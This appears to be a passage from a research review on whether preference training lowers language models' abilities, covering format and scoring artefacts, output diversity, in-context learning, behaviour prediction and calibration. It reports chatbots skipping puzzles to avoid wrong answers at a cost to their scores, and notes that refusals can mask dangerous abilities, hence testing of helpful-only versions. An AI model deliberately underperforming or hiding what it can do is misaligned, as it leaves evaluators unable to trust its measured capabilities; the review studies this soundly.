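The experimenter's explanation was that training punishes wrong answers, which creates a kind of tension that the model relieves by skipping. The experimenter did not mean this as a claim about feelings, but it implies that RLHF gives models a general tendency to avoid being wrong, even when this lowers their scores.

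A simpler explanation is that the chatbots had learned when people usually skip questions. Many exams and quizzes penalise wrong answers, and developers train chatbots to admit when they don't know something. Offering ten skips also suggests that the user expects the chatbot to use some. This would explain why the chatbots' number of skips changed with the number on offer. The experimenter took that change as evidence that the chatbots did not mistakenly believe wrong answers would be penalised.

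The experimenter rejected imitation of people as a cause of the skipping because the base model had also learned from human writing and didn't skip questions. But a base model may just continue the text, and after a list of 20 questions a likely continuation is a list of 20 answers, whatever the scoring rule. The base model may therefore have made the best choice without using the rule.

An experimenter could check this by changing the rules so that skipping is sometimes the better choice. One of Wang's tests gives 3 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a skip. If the chance of a right answer is *p*, an attempt is worth 4*p* − 1 points on average, which is more than the skip only when *p* is above 0.5. A base model that still attempted every hard puzzle would not be following the rule. Wang tested only instruction-tuned models, so the comparison with base models remains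 to be done.

The chatbots also skipped more puzzles when they received them one at a time and saw the correct answer after each. This fits the tension explanation, but the chatbots may also have inferred from a run of wrong answers that they would probably get the next one wrong. A better test would be to tell them plainly that wrong answers carry no penalty and that skipping can only lower the score. They should then stop skipping if they had misread the rules or were following a suggestion. If they kept skipping, a general avoidance of error would be more plausible.

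Wang's main experiment gives some reason to doubt that idea. In subjects where they were weak, the 16 chatbots answered alone and wrongly 60% of the time, although most versions of the test let them pass the work on. Telling them their own past scores did not help. If training had made these models avoid errors in general, they should have passed on far more of the work.

The forum experiment is also weak evidence. The experimenter reported more than 40 runs but no table of results, tried only one base model, and had another language model write the puzzles. One chatbot, a sarcastic character called Monday, never skipped a puzzle. Monday was probably ChatGPT with different instructions, and if so, changing the instructions was enough to stop the skipping. The chatbots also attempted every puzzle when they had to, so the experiment shows at most a change in when they answer, not a loss of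 mathematical ability.

### Testing a model that doesn't refuse

Refusals can hide whether a model is able to help with a cyberattack. A model that refuses every request scores zero, but someone might later find a way round the refusals. Developers therefore measure such dangerous abilities on a helpful-only model, a version that hasn't been trained to refuse.

In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online political influence campaign by itself. The released model refused, which alone could not show whether it had the ability. The helpful-only version tried, but fell well short of the ability such a campaign would need. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version in the same kind of test for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

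These tests compare the two versions on tasks that the released model is supposed to refuse, so a gap between their scores is not evidence of overhead. A test of the overhead hypothesis would use logic puzzles and algebra problems, and would need thousands of them to detect a small loss. If one version was right and the other wrong on 10% of questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be about 1.4 points with 500 questions and 0.3 points with 10,000, so the larger test could reliably detect a one-point loss.

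Comparing a model with its helpful-only version would isolate only the effect of teaching refusals, since the helpful-only version has usually had preference training too. Outside researchers can't make this comparison on commercial models, but they can suppress refusal in open ones. Scores on general benchmarks then usually stay about the same, which suggests that refusals hide little ability on those benchmarks, though they may hide more when the question is about the model's own internal state.

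## Do prompt format and scoring create false losses?

Prompt format and scoring can create false losses, some of them very large. They can also create false gains: practice with a test's format can raise a model's score enough to hide a real loss. These errors are harder to notice than refusals because they look like ordinary right and wrong answers in a table of scores.

### Why one prompt doesn't suit both models

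Experimenters usually give a base model a few questions with their answers, then a new question and the word "Answer:" for the model to continue. Chat models are post-trained on a different layout, the chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. If both models get the question-and-answer prompt, the chat model has to work in a layout that its post-training hardly used. Using the chat template for both would instead give the base model unfamiliar markers and no sign that a short, correct answer should follow.

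The scoring method can also favour a base model over a chat model. In many multiple-choice tests, the model doesn't write a reply, and the scoring program picks whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token. This works for a base model whose prompt includes five example questions, each answered with a single letter. But a chat model may be about to write "The correct answer is B", so nearly all of its probability is on "The". The program then ranks the four letters by the little probability left, and the top letter may differ from the answer the model would have written.

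If the model writes a reply, the scoring program has to find the answer in it. Suppose the vash puzzle has two options, A for yes and B for no, and the model replies, "A glim can't be a vash, so the answer is B." A program that takes the first standalone capital letter will record A. Longer replies leave more room for such mistakes, so training that makes a model wordier can lower its score without making it wrong more often. Similar mistakes may explain why Xie and colleagues' untouched chatbot did so badly on MATH-500.

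How much a single model appears to improve can depend on the test format. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compares saved versions of OLMo 7B, an open model, from different points in its pretraining. On an analogy task, the model showed its ability earlier in training when it chose between given answers than when it had to produce one. On a word-prediction task, performance measured directly from the model's probabilities reached a high level early and stayed there, but it seemed to keep improving when the experimenters asked the model in words what should come next. The study did not involve preference training, but comparisons of models before and after RLHF have the same weakness.

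### A gap that changes sign

In a hypothetical experiment, a base model and a tuned version of it answer the same questions in two formats.

| Correct answers | Worked examples in plain text | Bare question in a chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 45% |
| Tuned model | 64% | 74% |
| *Tuned minus base* | *−6* | *+29* |

An evaluator who used only the worked examples would report an alignment tax of 6 points, while one who used only the chat template would report a 29-point improvement from tuning.

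Each column shows the effect of training with the format held fixed, and each row shows the effect of the format with the weights held fixed. Moving to the chat template lowers the base model's score by 25 points and raises the tuned model's by 10. The 35-point difference between these effects is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of training depends on the format. With an interaction this large, the average effect of training across the two formats (a gain of 11.5 points) means very little, because a different pair of formats would give a different average.

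The comparison is more useful when each model is tested in the format that suits it. Here that gives 74% against 70%, a gain of 4 points. The experimenter should choose each model's format on a separate set of questions, since the highest of several scores on the same set may be partly due to luck.

Researchers can separate out scoring errors in a similar way. Suppose a person reads the tuned model's replies to the worked examples and finds that 8 in every 100 were correct but unreadable to the scoring program. Counting those replies as correct raises the model's score from 64% to 72%, which turns the apparent loss of 6 points into a gain of 2.

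### The GPT-4 dispute

GPT-4 showed a false loss of this kind in 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of the model, and its first results appeared to show a steep decline. Scientific American reported that GPT-4 had recognised 97.6% of a set of prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June. The share of its programs that ran as written had also dropped sharply.

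Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score. They tried 500 non-prime numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". They also pointed out that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. The newer version added text around its programs, which alone was enough to make them fail.

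Chen and colleagues then revised their paper. They added 500 composite numbers, tested the code again with the extra text removed, and added new tasks. One was to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1.

| GPT-4, percentage correct | March 2023 | June 2023 |
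|---|---|---|
| Code, as the model wrote it | 52.0 | 10.0 |
| Code, with extra text removed | 52.0 | 70.0 |
| Primes, told to think step by step | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Primes, asked only for the answer | 59.6 | 51.0 |
| Happy numbers, told to think step by step | 83.6 | 35.2 |
| Happy numbers, asked only for the answer | 27.0 | 32.0 |

In the code test, the June version put triple quotation marks before and after each program. Many websites use these marks to format code, but Python can't run them. Without them, the 42-point loss became an 18-point gain. With only 50 problems, that gain is a little under two standard errors and may be chance, but there is no sign that GPT-4 lost its ability to program. Chen and colleagues still count the marks as a fault because they had asked for code only. That is reasonable, since the marks would have broken a company's software if it ran GPT-4's output directly.

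The result for primes is harder to interpret because Narayanan and Kapoor thought every version was equally bad at the task, which seems to conflict with the March version's 84%. The choice of composite numbers probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in 5 or an even digit. A model could score about 84% on their test by calling those numbers composite and everything else prime. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors to prevent such shortcuts. Chen and colleagues' examples fit this explanation, since the March version correctly rejected 16,450 and 9,175 but wrongly claimed that 4,323 isn't divisible by 3. So although the March version beat the June version, its 84% is poor evidence that it could test for primes.

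GPT-4 clearly wrote much less in June than in March. When told to think step by step about whether a number was prime, the March version averaged 638 characters and the June version 4, just enough for "[No]". The June version called nearly 99% of the numbers composite. On happy numbers, the average reply shrank from 2,164 characters to 10. When the experimenters asked only for the answer, the June version scored 5 points higher on happy numbers, a difference small enough to be chance. The large loss therefore appeared only when the March version showed its working and the June version didn't. These tests can't show whether the June version could still have done the working, though adding solved examples to the prompt might have settled that.

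Some of the improvements in the same study were also doubtful. In March, GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" and then reason its way to the correct conclusion that a number was prime, but it was scored on the "No". In June it put the reasoning first, and its score rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On questions that required searching Wikipedia through the software LangChain, GPT-4 rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version had given answers in a form that LangChain couldn't read. When GPT-4 had to put "yes" or "no" in square brackets, its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, apparently because the June version capitalised the word.

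Outsiders could not see what OpenAI had changed between March and June, so even a real loss would not have been evidence that preference training had caused it. But the June version was more cautious, answering 5% of a set of sensitive questions compared with 21% in March. Chen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had strengthened its safety measures. If this caution had made the whole model worse, its code should have become less correct, and it did not. In slides from October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same ability.

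### The chess puzzle

Chess seemed to provide a stronger case. In November 2024, a blogger called Dynomight had a range of language models play Stockfish, a chess program, on its easier settings. Most played terribly. The exception was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), it could play competitively against Stockfish. In *Rauno's Shortform*, Rauno recalled that people had reported a similar gap a year earlier and described it as a weakness of RLHF-trained models.

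A completion model receives a chess game in a familiar form, the kind of record common in chess databases. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, gave one model a heading that named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, followed by their ratings and the opening move "1. e4". The model continued with "e5", a standard reply. A chat model usually receives the moves in a conversation, with an instruction to choose the next one.

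Dynomight's second round of experiments found that much of GPT-4o's apparent weakness at chess came from the prompt format. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, describes the two prompt changes that helped GPT-4o most. One was to include three examples of games with a valid next move. The other was to have the model repeat all the moves so far before giving a new one, which may have helped it keep track of the board. With these changes, GPT-4o played almost as well as the completion model.

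The scoring probably exaggerated the gap too. If an OpenAI model failed to produce a legal move in ten attempts, Dynomight's program chose one at random. Rauno mentions an earlier test in which GPT-4 lost many of its games to the completion model by proposing illegal moves. Under such rules, a model that understands the position but sometimes writes an illegal move will score like a beginner.

Training data may explain why no other company's models showed any talent for chess at the time. Willison quotes a 2023 OpenAI paper, according to which GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, restricted to players rated 1800 or higher (the level of a strong amateur). This doesn't explain why OpenAI's chat models played worse than its completion model, and Dynomight's experiments didn't establish how the conversation format makes play worse. Dynomight also found that base and chat models from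 other companies differed much less, though these models played so badly that they had little room to get worse.

Another experiment, published on an internet forum, suggests that better prompts can't remove the whole gap. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model, positions from several thousand games. It made illegal moves in roughly 5% to 25% of them, depending on the prompt, while the completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did so in at most 0.25%. After the researchers fine-tuned the chat model on good moves, the wording of the prompt mattered much less, but the model still made more illegal moves when it received the game one message at a time instead of as a single record. No version became as reliable as the completion model. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chat format or the earlier chat training had a lasting effect, and more fine-tuning might also have closed the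 gap. With the best prompts, the chat model's legal moves were about as good as the completion model's.

Good formats are also hard to guess. Three solved examples helped GPT-4o a great deal, but in the forum experiment, adding three sample moves to show the notation made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* adds that the need for a special prompt can disappear. Its author remembered that GPT-4 could play legally only with a certain prompt, but found some months later that it could play legally for a long time without one.

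None of this measures how RLHF affected the models' chess play. OpenAI had trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to follow instructions, so it isn't a base model, and nobody outside the company could test GPT-4o as it was before its chat training.

### Practice on the test's format

So far the format has mostly made tuned models look worse than they are. It can also make them look better, because post-training often includes exam-style questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". The model has practised the kind of task on the test but, unlike in cheating, has not seen the actual questions.

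They studied 56 base models, the smallest with 70 million parameters and the largest with 70 billion, and fitted this equation to their scores:

*accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log compute − threshold) + θ × newer*

Compute is the amount of calculation used in pretraining. "Newer" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same compute. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K, and the advantage shrank to half a point on each benchmark.

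Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran a simpler experiment that changed only the format. ARC is a set of school science questions with four options each. In the "cloze" format, the model sees only the question, and the scorer takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In the multiple-choice format, the model sees all four options and picks a letter. Newer and older models differed by 0.1 points in the cloze format and by 12 points in the multiple-choice format. After equal training on other multiple-choice questions, the 12-point gap shrank to 1.4. On MMLU, the usual gap of about 7 points fell below 1 point in the cloze format.

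The results on ARC and MMLU are good evidence that the newer models were better at multiple-choice tests without knowing more. The GSM8K result is less clear. Practice on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as the format, so it could have hidden a real difference between the models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues mainly compared base models, but they found similar results in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. The same effect could raise the scores of preference-trained models. Suppose RLHF lowers a model's real ability on MMLU by 3 points, while exam-style questions elsewhere in its post-training add 7 points through familiarity with the format. The finished model would score 4 points higher than the base model, which would hide the loss. Some developers, including those of the Qwen models, also put instruction data into pretraining, so a model labelled "base" may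 already be well practised in the format.

Giving both versions the same practice before the test should remove this advantage, but it can also repair a real loss. If RLHF had made a model forget some algebra, 600,000 mathematics problems would probably teach it again. A loss that remains after equal practice is convincing, but one that disappears could have been real or caused by the format. The cloze format avoids this problem because it needs no further training, but it only works for questions with short, fixed answers.

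### A fair comparison

A fair test of preference training would compare copies of one model saved just before and just after that training. The experimenters would try several prompt formats on each copy, including worked examples and the chat template. They would choose each copy's best format using one set of questions, then measure the gap between the copies on another. They would also publish the scores for the rejected formats, so that readers could see whether the gap changes sign.

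People who don't know which copy wrote each reply should check the program's scoring. The most important replies to check are those where the program scored the two copies differently or found no answer. Checking a random sample of the rest would help estimate how often the program misses a correct answer there.

To test safety tuning in particular, the experimenters also need a control that Huang and colleagues' study lacked. The control is a second copy of the same starting model, trained with the same settings on the same number of harmless examples, with replies of similar length and style. If the overhead hypothesis is right, the copy trained on refusals will do worse than the control.

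The number of questions depends on how often the two copies differ. If both answer every question, each question has three possible results: only the first copy is right, only the second is right, or they do equally well. Let *d* be the share of questions on which exactly one copy is right, and *g* the true gap between their scores. The standard error of the measured gap on *n* questions is then √((*d* − *g*²) ÷ *n*). To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors. This gives:

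*n = 7.85 × (d − g²) ÷ g²*

| Questions on which exactly one copy is right | Questions needed to detect a 1-point gap |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 |
| 10% | 7,800 |
| 20% | 15,700 |

In the middle row, only one of the two copies would be right on about 780 questions. With a 1-point loss, the tuned copy would get 429 of these wrong and 351 right. If the copies instead answered separate sets of questions, and each got about 80% right, each would need about 25,000 questions to detect that loss.

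Chen and colleagues' results give a rough idea of which row is realistic. Between March and June, GPT-4 changed 12.2% of its answers on a medical exam. Some of those changes were from one wrong answer to another, so *d* was at most 12.2%, and detecting a 1-point gap would have taken up to 9,600 questions. MATH-500 has 500 questions, and GPQA's Diamond subset has 198. The questions should also be separate problems, since a hundred rewordings of the vash puzzle would mostly measure performance on that one puzzle.

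Adding test questions doesn't remove the random variation between training runs. If scores from identical training runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between one safety-tuned copy and one control has a standard error of 1.4 points, however long the test. Reducing that to 0.35 would take about 16 runs of each kind. This would be very expensive for a large commercial model, but Huang and colleagues' safety tuning was so quick that 32 runs of that size would take them about a working day.

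## Does preference training weaken open-ended and abstract tasks?

Preference training makes models worse at some open-ended tasks, and these tasks provide the clearest evidence of a decline that refusals don't explain. A model that has learned to give one good answer does worse when the task calls for many different ones, such as picking numbers at random. The evidence on abstract tasks, such as working out a pattern from examples, is more mixed.

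### Random numbers and hiding places

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They asked each model 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, with a mild preference for 7. All the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, as people tend to, and Meta's own version gave it most of the time. Sharpening would have this effect, since it turns a slight preference into a strong one.

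The models also played rock paper scissors against a program that could read their probabilities for the next move. If a model plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the program plays paper, so the model loses half the rounds and wins a quarter. A model can break even only by playing each move a third of the time. In hide and seek, the model picked one of seven hiding places and the program searched the one the model was most likely to pick.

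| Win rate minus loss rate, in points | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing evenly | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| After SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| After SFT and DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| After SFT, DPO and RLVR | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

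The post-trained models in the table come from successive stages of the Tulu 3 recipe, so comparing them isolates the effect of preference training. DPO lowered all four scores, by 9.5 to 36.4 points. SFT lowered the hide and seek score more than DPO did, and RLVR changed little. Each model played 5,000 rounds of rock paper scissors, so chance can't explain the drops after DPO.

The practical effect is small, because a chatbot that can run a program can use one to generate random numbers. But the result shows that preference training can make a model much worse at a harmless task.

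### Poems, mottos and metaphors

West and Potts also had people compare four-line poems by the base model and two of the post-trained versions, all with 70 billion parameters. On each of four topics, the base model wrote the poem that people judged most original, but never the one they judged most pleasant. If the three models were equally original, the base model would rank first for originality on all four topics only about once in 81 times. The sample is small, with five poems per model on each topic. People's preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08), so training on them would favour pleasant poems over original ones.

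Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied sameness on a larger scale by giving 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. For 79% of requests, a model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

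Some of this similarity comes from answering the same request. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed many of the original answers and picked out pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat ideas, but less than the raw scores suggest.

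Nobody knows whether people's metaphors for time would be more varied than those of language models. The river is a very old one, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Jiang and colleagues did not compare base models with post-trained ones, so their results can't show that preference training caused the sameness. They leave open whether it comes from pretraining or alignment.

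### Which training stage narrows the answers?

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the narrowing through saved versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed.

In the Instruct models, which answer directly, SFT removed 38% of the base model's variety, and DPO removed another 23% of the original amount. In the Think models, which write a chain of thought first, SFT removed 62% and DPO only 4%. RLVR changed variety by 5 points or less in both. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its variety on average.

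Preference training narrows answers, but often less than SFT does, and the amount depends on the model's earlier training. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the Think models lost so much variety during SFT because only two other models had written their example answers. The Instruct models started from the Think models' SFT version and then trained on examples from more sources, which restored some variety.

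*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) also reports that variety in the older OLMo 2 fell after SFT, again after DPO and again after RLVR. Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF helped models generalise to new inputs but made their answers less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts.

A narrower set of answers can also be a better one. The final Think and Instruct models wrote stories that were about 63% less varied than the base model's, yet a language model acting as judge preferred them more than 97% of the time. Some of the variety that training removes consists of mistakes. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the drop in variety remained when Karouzos and colleagues looked at correct answers alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so most of the variety lost there was among good answers.

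### One attempt or many

For problems with a right answer, researchers separate reliability from range by counting attempts. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the chance of success on a problem is *p* each time, then:

*chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

Suppose a base model has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems. Its pass@1 is 20%, and its pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, is 97%. After training, it solves seven of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other three. Pass@1 has risen to 63%, while pass@16 has fallen to 70%. The trained model is much better for someone who asks once, but a mathematician who can run many attempts and check each one can no longer use it to solve three of the problems.

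Karouzos and colleagues cite two findings of this kind from 2025, though neither is about preference training. Dang and colleagues found that SFT raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k, and Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook RLVR-trained models when both had many attempts. Other groups dispute the second result and report that longer, better-controlled reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems.

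On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues found no such reversal. The base model solved 56% in one attempt and the final Think model 93%, but all the models solved 94% to 97% within 16 attempts. Post-training made the model much more reliable without taking away its ability to solve problems it could solve before, though GSM8K may be too easy to show a loss. Pass@k is also a poor measure of ability when answers are easy to guess. On a four-option test, blind guessing would get 99% of questions right at least once in 16 attempts.

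### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety in creative writing with a simple prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a user who wants a joke about coffee asks for five jokes and the probability of each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

The probabilities may not matter much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Zhang and colleagues' prompt with a plain request for all the answers the model could think of. On simple questions with many answers, using up to 100 attempts, the plain request reached 92% coverage with a small Llama model and 93% with GPT-4o, compared with 89% and 78% for Zhang and colleagues' prompt.

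A list is also an easier task than a series of separate answers, because the model can see what it has already written and avoid repeating it. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers at once, the fully trained 70-billion-parameter Tulu model spread its choices more evenly than the base model did. In a list, the post-trained models could produce every number, but their choices still weren't random. They most often gave ten different numbers, which only about one in 650 truly random sequences would contain. The base models' sequences most often contained three repeats, as truly random sequences do.

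Rewording the request also helps, though perhaps less than it seems. When Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of metaphors using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers too unclear to classify. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, so some of the extra variety may be in the wording.

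Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompts and settings alone can't fix the narrowing. But they tested this by stopping the Think models from writing a chain of thought, which left variety as low as before. They did not ask for several answers at once, so their result doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues'. Training did not remove the variety that a prompt can recover. The remaining third could be lost, or it could need a better prompt.

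### Learning a pattern from examples

A model may also need to learn something new from the prompt. For example, it might have to predict a person's next survey answer from their answers to 20 other questions, or work out the rule that separates shapes labelled "glim" from shapes labelled "torp". General knowledge helps only a little, because the model has to adjust to the particular person or rule.

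In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They tried three prompt formats on each tuned model and kept its best result, so that a formatting problem was less likely to look like a loss of ability. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, which also had examples in the prompt, tuning lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8.

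Tuning often reduced accuracy only slightly. On the World Values Survey, the tuned Gemma model predicted 40.4% of answers correctly, compared with 42.1% for the base model. Confidence changed more. The base model gave people's actual answers a probability of about 22% on average (a geometric mean). The tuned model's average was less than 2%, because when it was wrong it gave the correct answer almost no probability.

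The benchmark's number game is closer to abstract reasoning. People see a few numbers that follow a hidden rule and judge whether other numbers fit it, and the model predicts one person's judgments. All three tuned models predicted these judgments slightly more accurately than their base versions, although two were again too confident. This is evidence against a general loss of the ability to learn rules.

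Sorensen and colleagues then trained the base models on many tasks of this type, with the examples in each prompt. On new tasks, the resulting models usually matched the base models and sometimes beat them, so fine-tuning doesn't have to damage this ability. The experiment doesn't show whether the ordinary tuned models could recover it, because the new training started from the base models.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) did test recovery in a deliberately extreme case. They used questions with two reasonable answers to train models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. They used SFT on three models, DPO on one and RLHF on another. In each case, the more they trained a model, the less it followed an explicit instruction to answer from the other side. Weakening the KL penalty made this worse.

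To find out why, Dierking and colleagues asked the models to identify which answer matched the other side. On the questions where the models had ignored the instruction, they usually failed at this too, so they were not just refusing to comply. Yet some models that could no longer choose the right option could still argue for that side in their own words. Further training only on identifying answers restored much of the lost ability. This training may have uncovered an ability the models still had, or taught it to them again. Dierking and colleagues don't claim that ordinary chatbots are this one-sided, since developers train them on many goals at once.

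### Predicting what people will do

Base models are much better than post-trained ones at predicting how people behave in long games, but worse when the game has only one round. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on how closely their predicted probabilities tracked 10,050 human decisions. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to split money that loses value each round. The model reads the history and gives a probability that the person will accept the current offer.

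| Comparisons won | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| One-round games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models' advantage in the longer games did not depend on prompt format. They still won about five times as often as the post-trained models, whether both received plain text or both received the chat template. Explicitly asking the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the post-trained ones either.

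Shapira and colleagues think that post-trained models predict what people ought to do rather than what they actually do. The workers who rate answers reward cooperative and fair ones, but real players bluff and retaliate. One-round games have no earlier betrayal to punish, and both people's choices and the post-trained models' predictions are closer to the textbook solution. The same pattern appeared within the bargaining game, where post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on.

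They argue that forgetting can't be the main cause, because it would make post-trained models worse at everything. But forgetting mostly affects skills that the training neglects, and using a long history could be one of them. Zhu and colleagues' Qwen model, for example, began to ignore earlier turns after DPO on single exchanges. Testing the models on long games in which people play by the textbook could separate the two explanations. If post-trained models still predicted badly, the length of the history would more likely be the cause. Either way, the post-trained models' wins in one-round games and lotteries are evidence against the idea that post-training makes models worse in general.

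### An earlier checkpoint for philosophy?

If training narrows a model's thinking, an earlier version might be better at work that needs unusual ideas. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, a Substack essay, proposes that the best version may be an intermediate checkpoint, a copy saved partway through post-training. Its author hasn't tested this and doesn't know of anyone who has.

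The essay attributes the problem mainly to RLVR, not RLHF. RLVR usually gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer, so a model may learn to give settled answers to questions that have none. Philosophers often have to reject the question. The essay suggests testing this with questions that contain false premises, such as why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent (he didn't), and having trained philosophers grade the reasoning rather than the conclusion. It also concedes that later training helps a model check its steps and keep a long argument coherent, which philosophy also requires.

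The Olmo results suggest that stopping just before RLVR would preserve little extra variety, because SFT and DPO had already removed most of it. A checkpoint from before SFT would produce more varied but much less reliable output, so someone would have to pick the few good arguments out from many bad ones.

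## Does RLHF make models worse at knowing when they are right?

RLHF often makes a model overconfident, but there is only weak evidence that it makes the model worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. An overconfident model may still be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and in that case a simple correction to its probabilities can undo most of the harm. In the most direct comparison of a base model with its post-trained version, the post-trained model was slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on one set of questions, slightly better on another, and worse by a larger margin on science questions.

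### GPT-4 and other early measurements

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An experimenter sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, then compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

*ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group × gap between accuracy and average confidence)*

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right. It gives another 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

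OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known before-and-after figures. On a subset of the MMLU exam questions, the ECE of GPT-4's probabilities for the options A to D was 0.007 in the base model and 0.074 after post-training. On average, the model's confidence was off by less than one percentage point before post-training and by about seven points afterwards. Calibration changed much more than the exam scores described earlier, but this comparison also covers all of GPT-4's post-training, not just RLHF.

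Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) had reported a similar result a year earlier. A model looked badly calibrated after RLHF, but adjusting all its probabilities with a single temperature of 2.5 removed most of the miscalibration.

A model's token probabilities are also only one sign of its confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes them from the percentage a model states in words and from behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared token probabilities with stated percentages in chatbots trained with RLHF, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. The stated percentages were usually better calibrated, often with about half the ECE. So even where RLHF had distorted the probabilities, the models could still give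 a more realistic estimate when asked.

These results are old, and few developers have published newer ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. They also state as a general rule that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration, but they cite only OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as evidence.

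*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) suggests that further training need not make a model overconfident. It measured the calibration of models that handle both images and text, before and after fine-tuning, and found no consistent change. The study looked at fine-tuning in general, not RLHF in particular, so it doesn't contradict the GPT-4 result.

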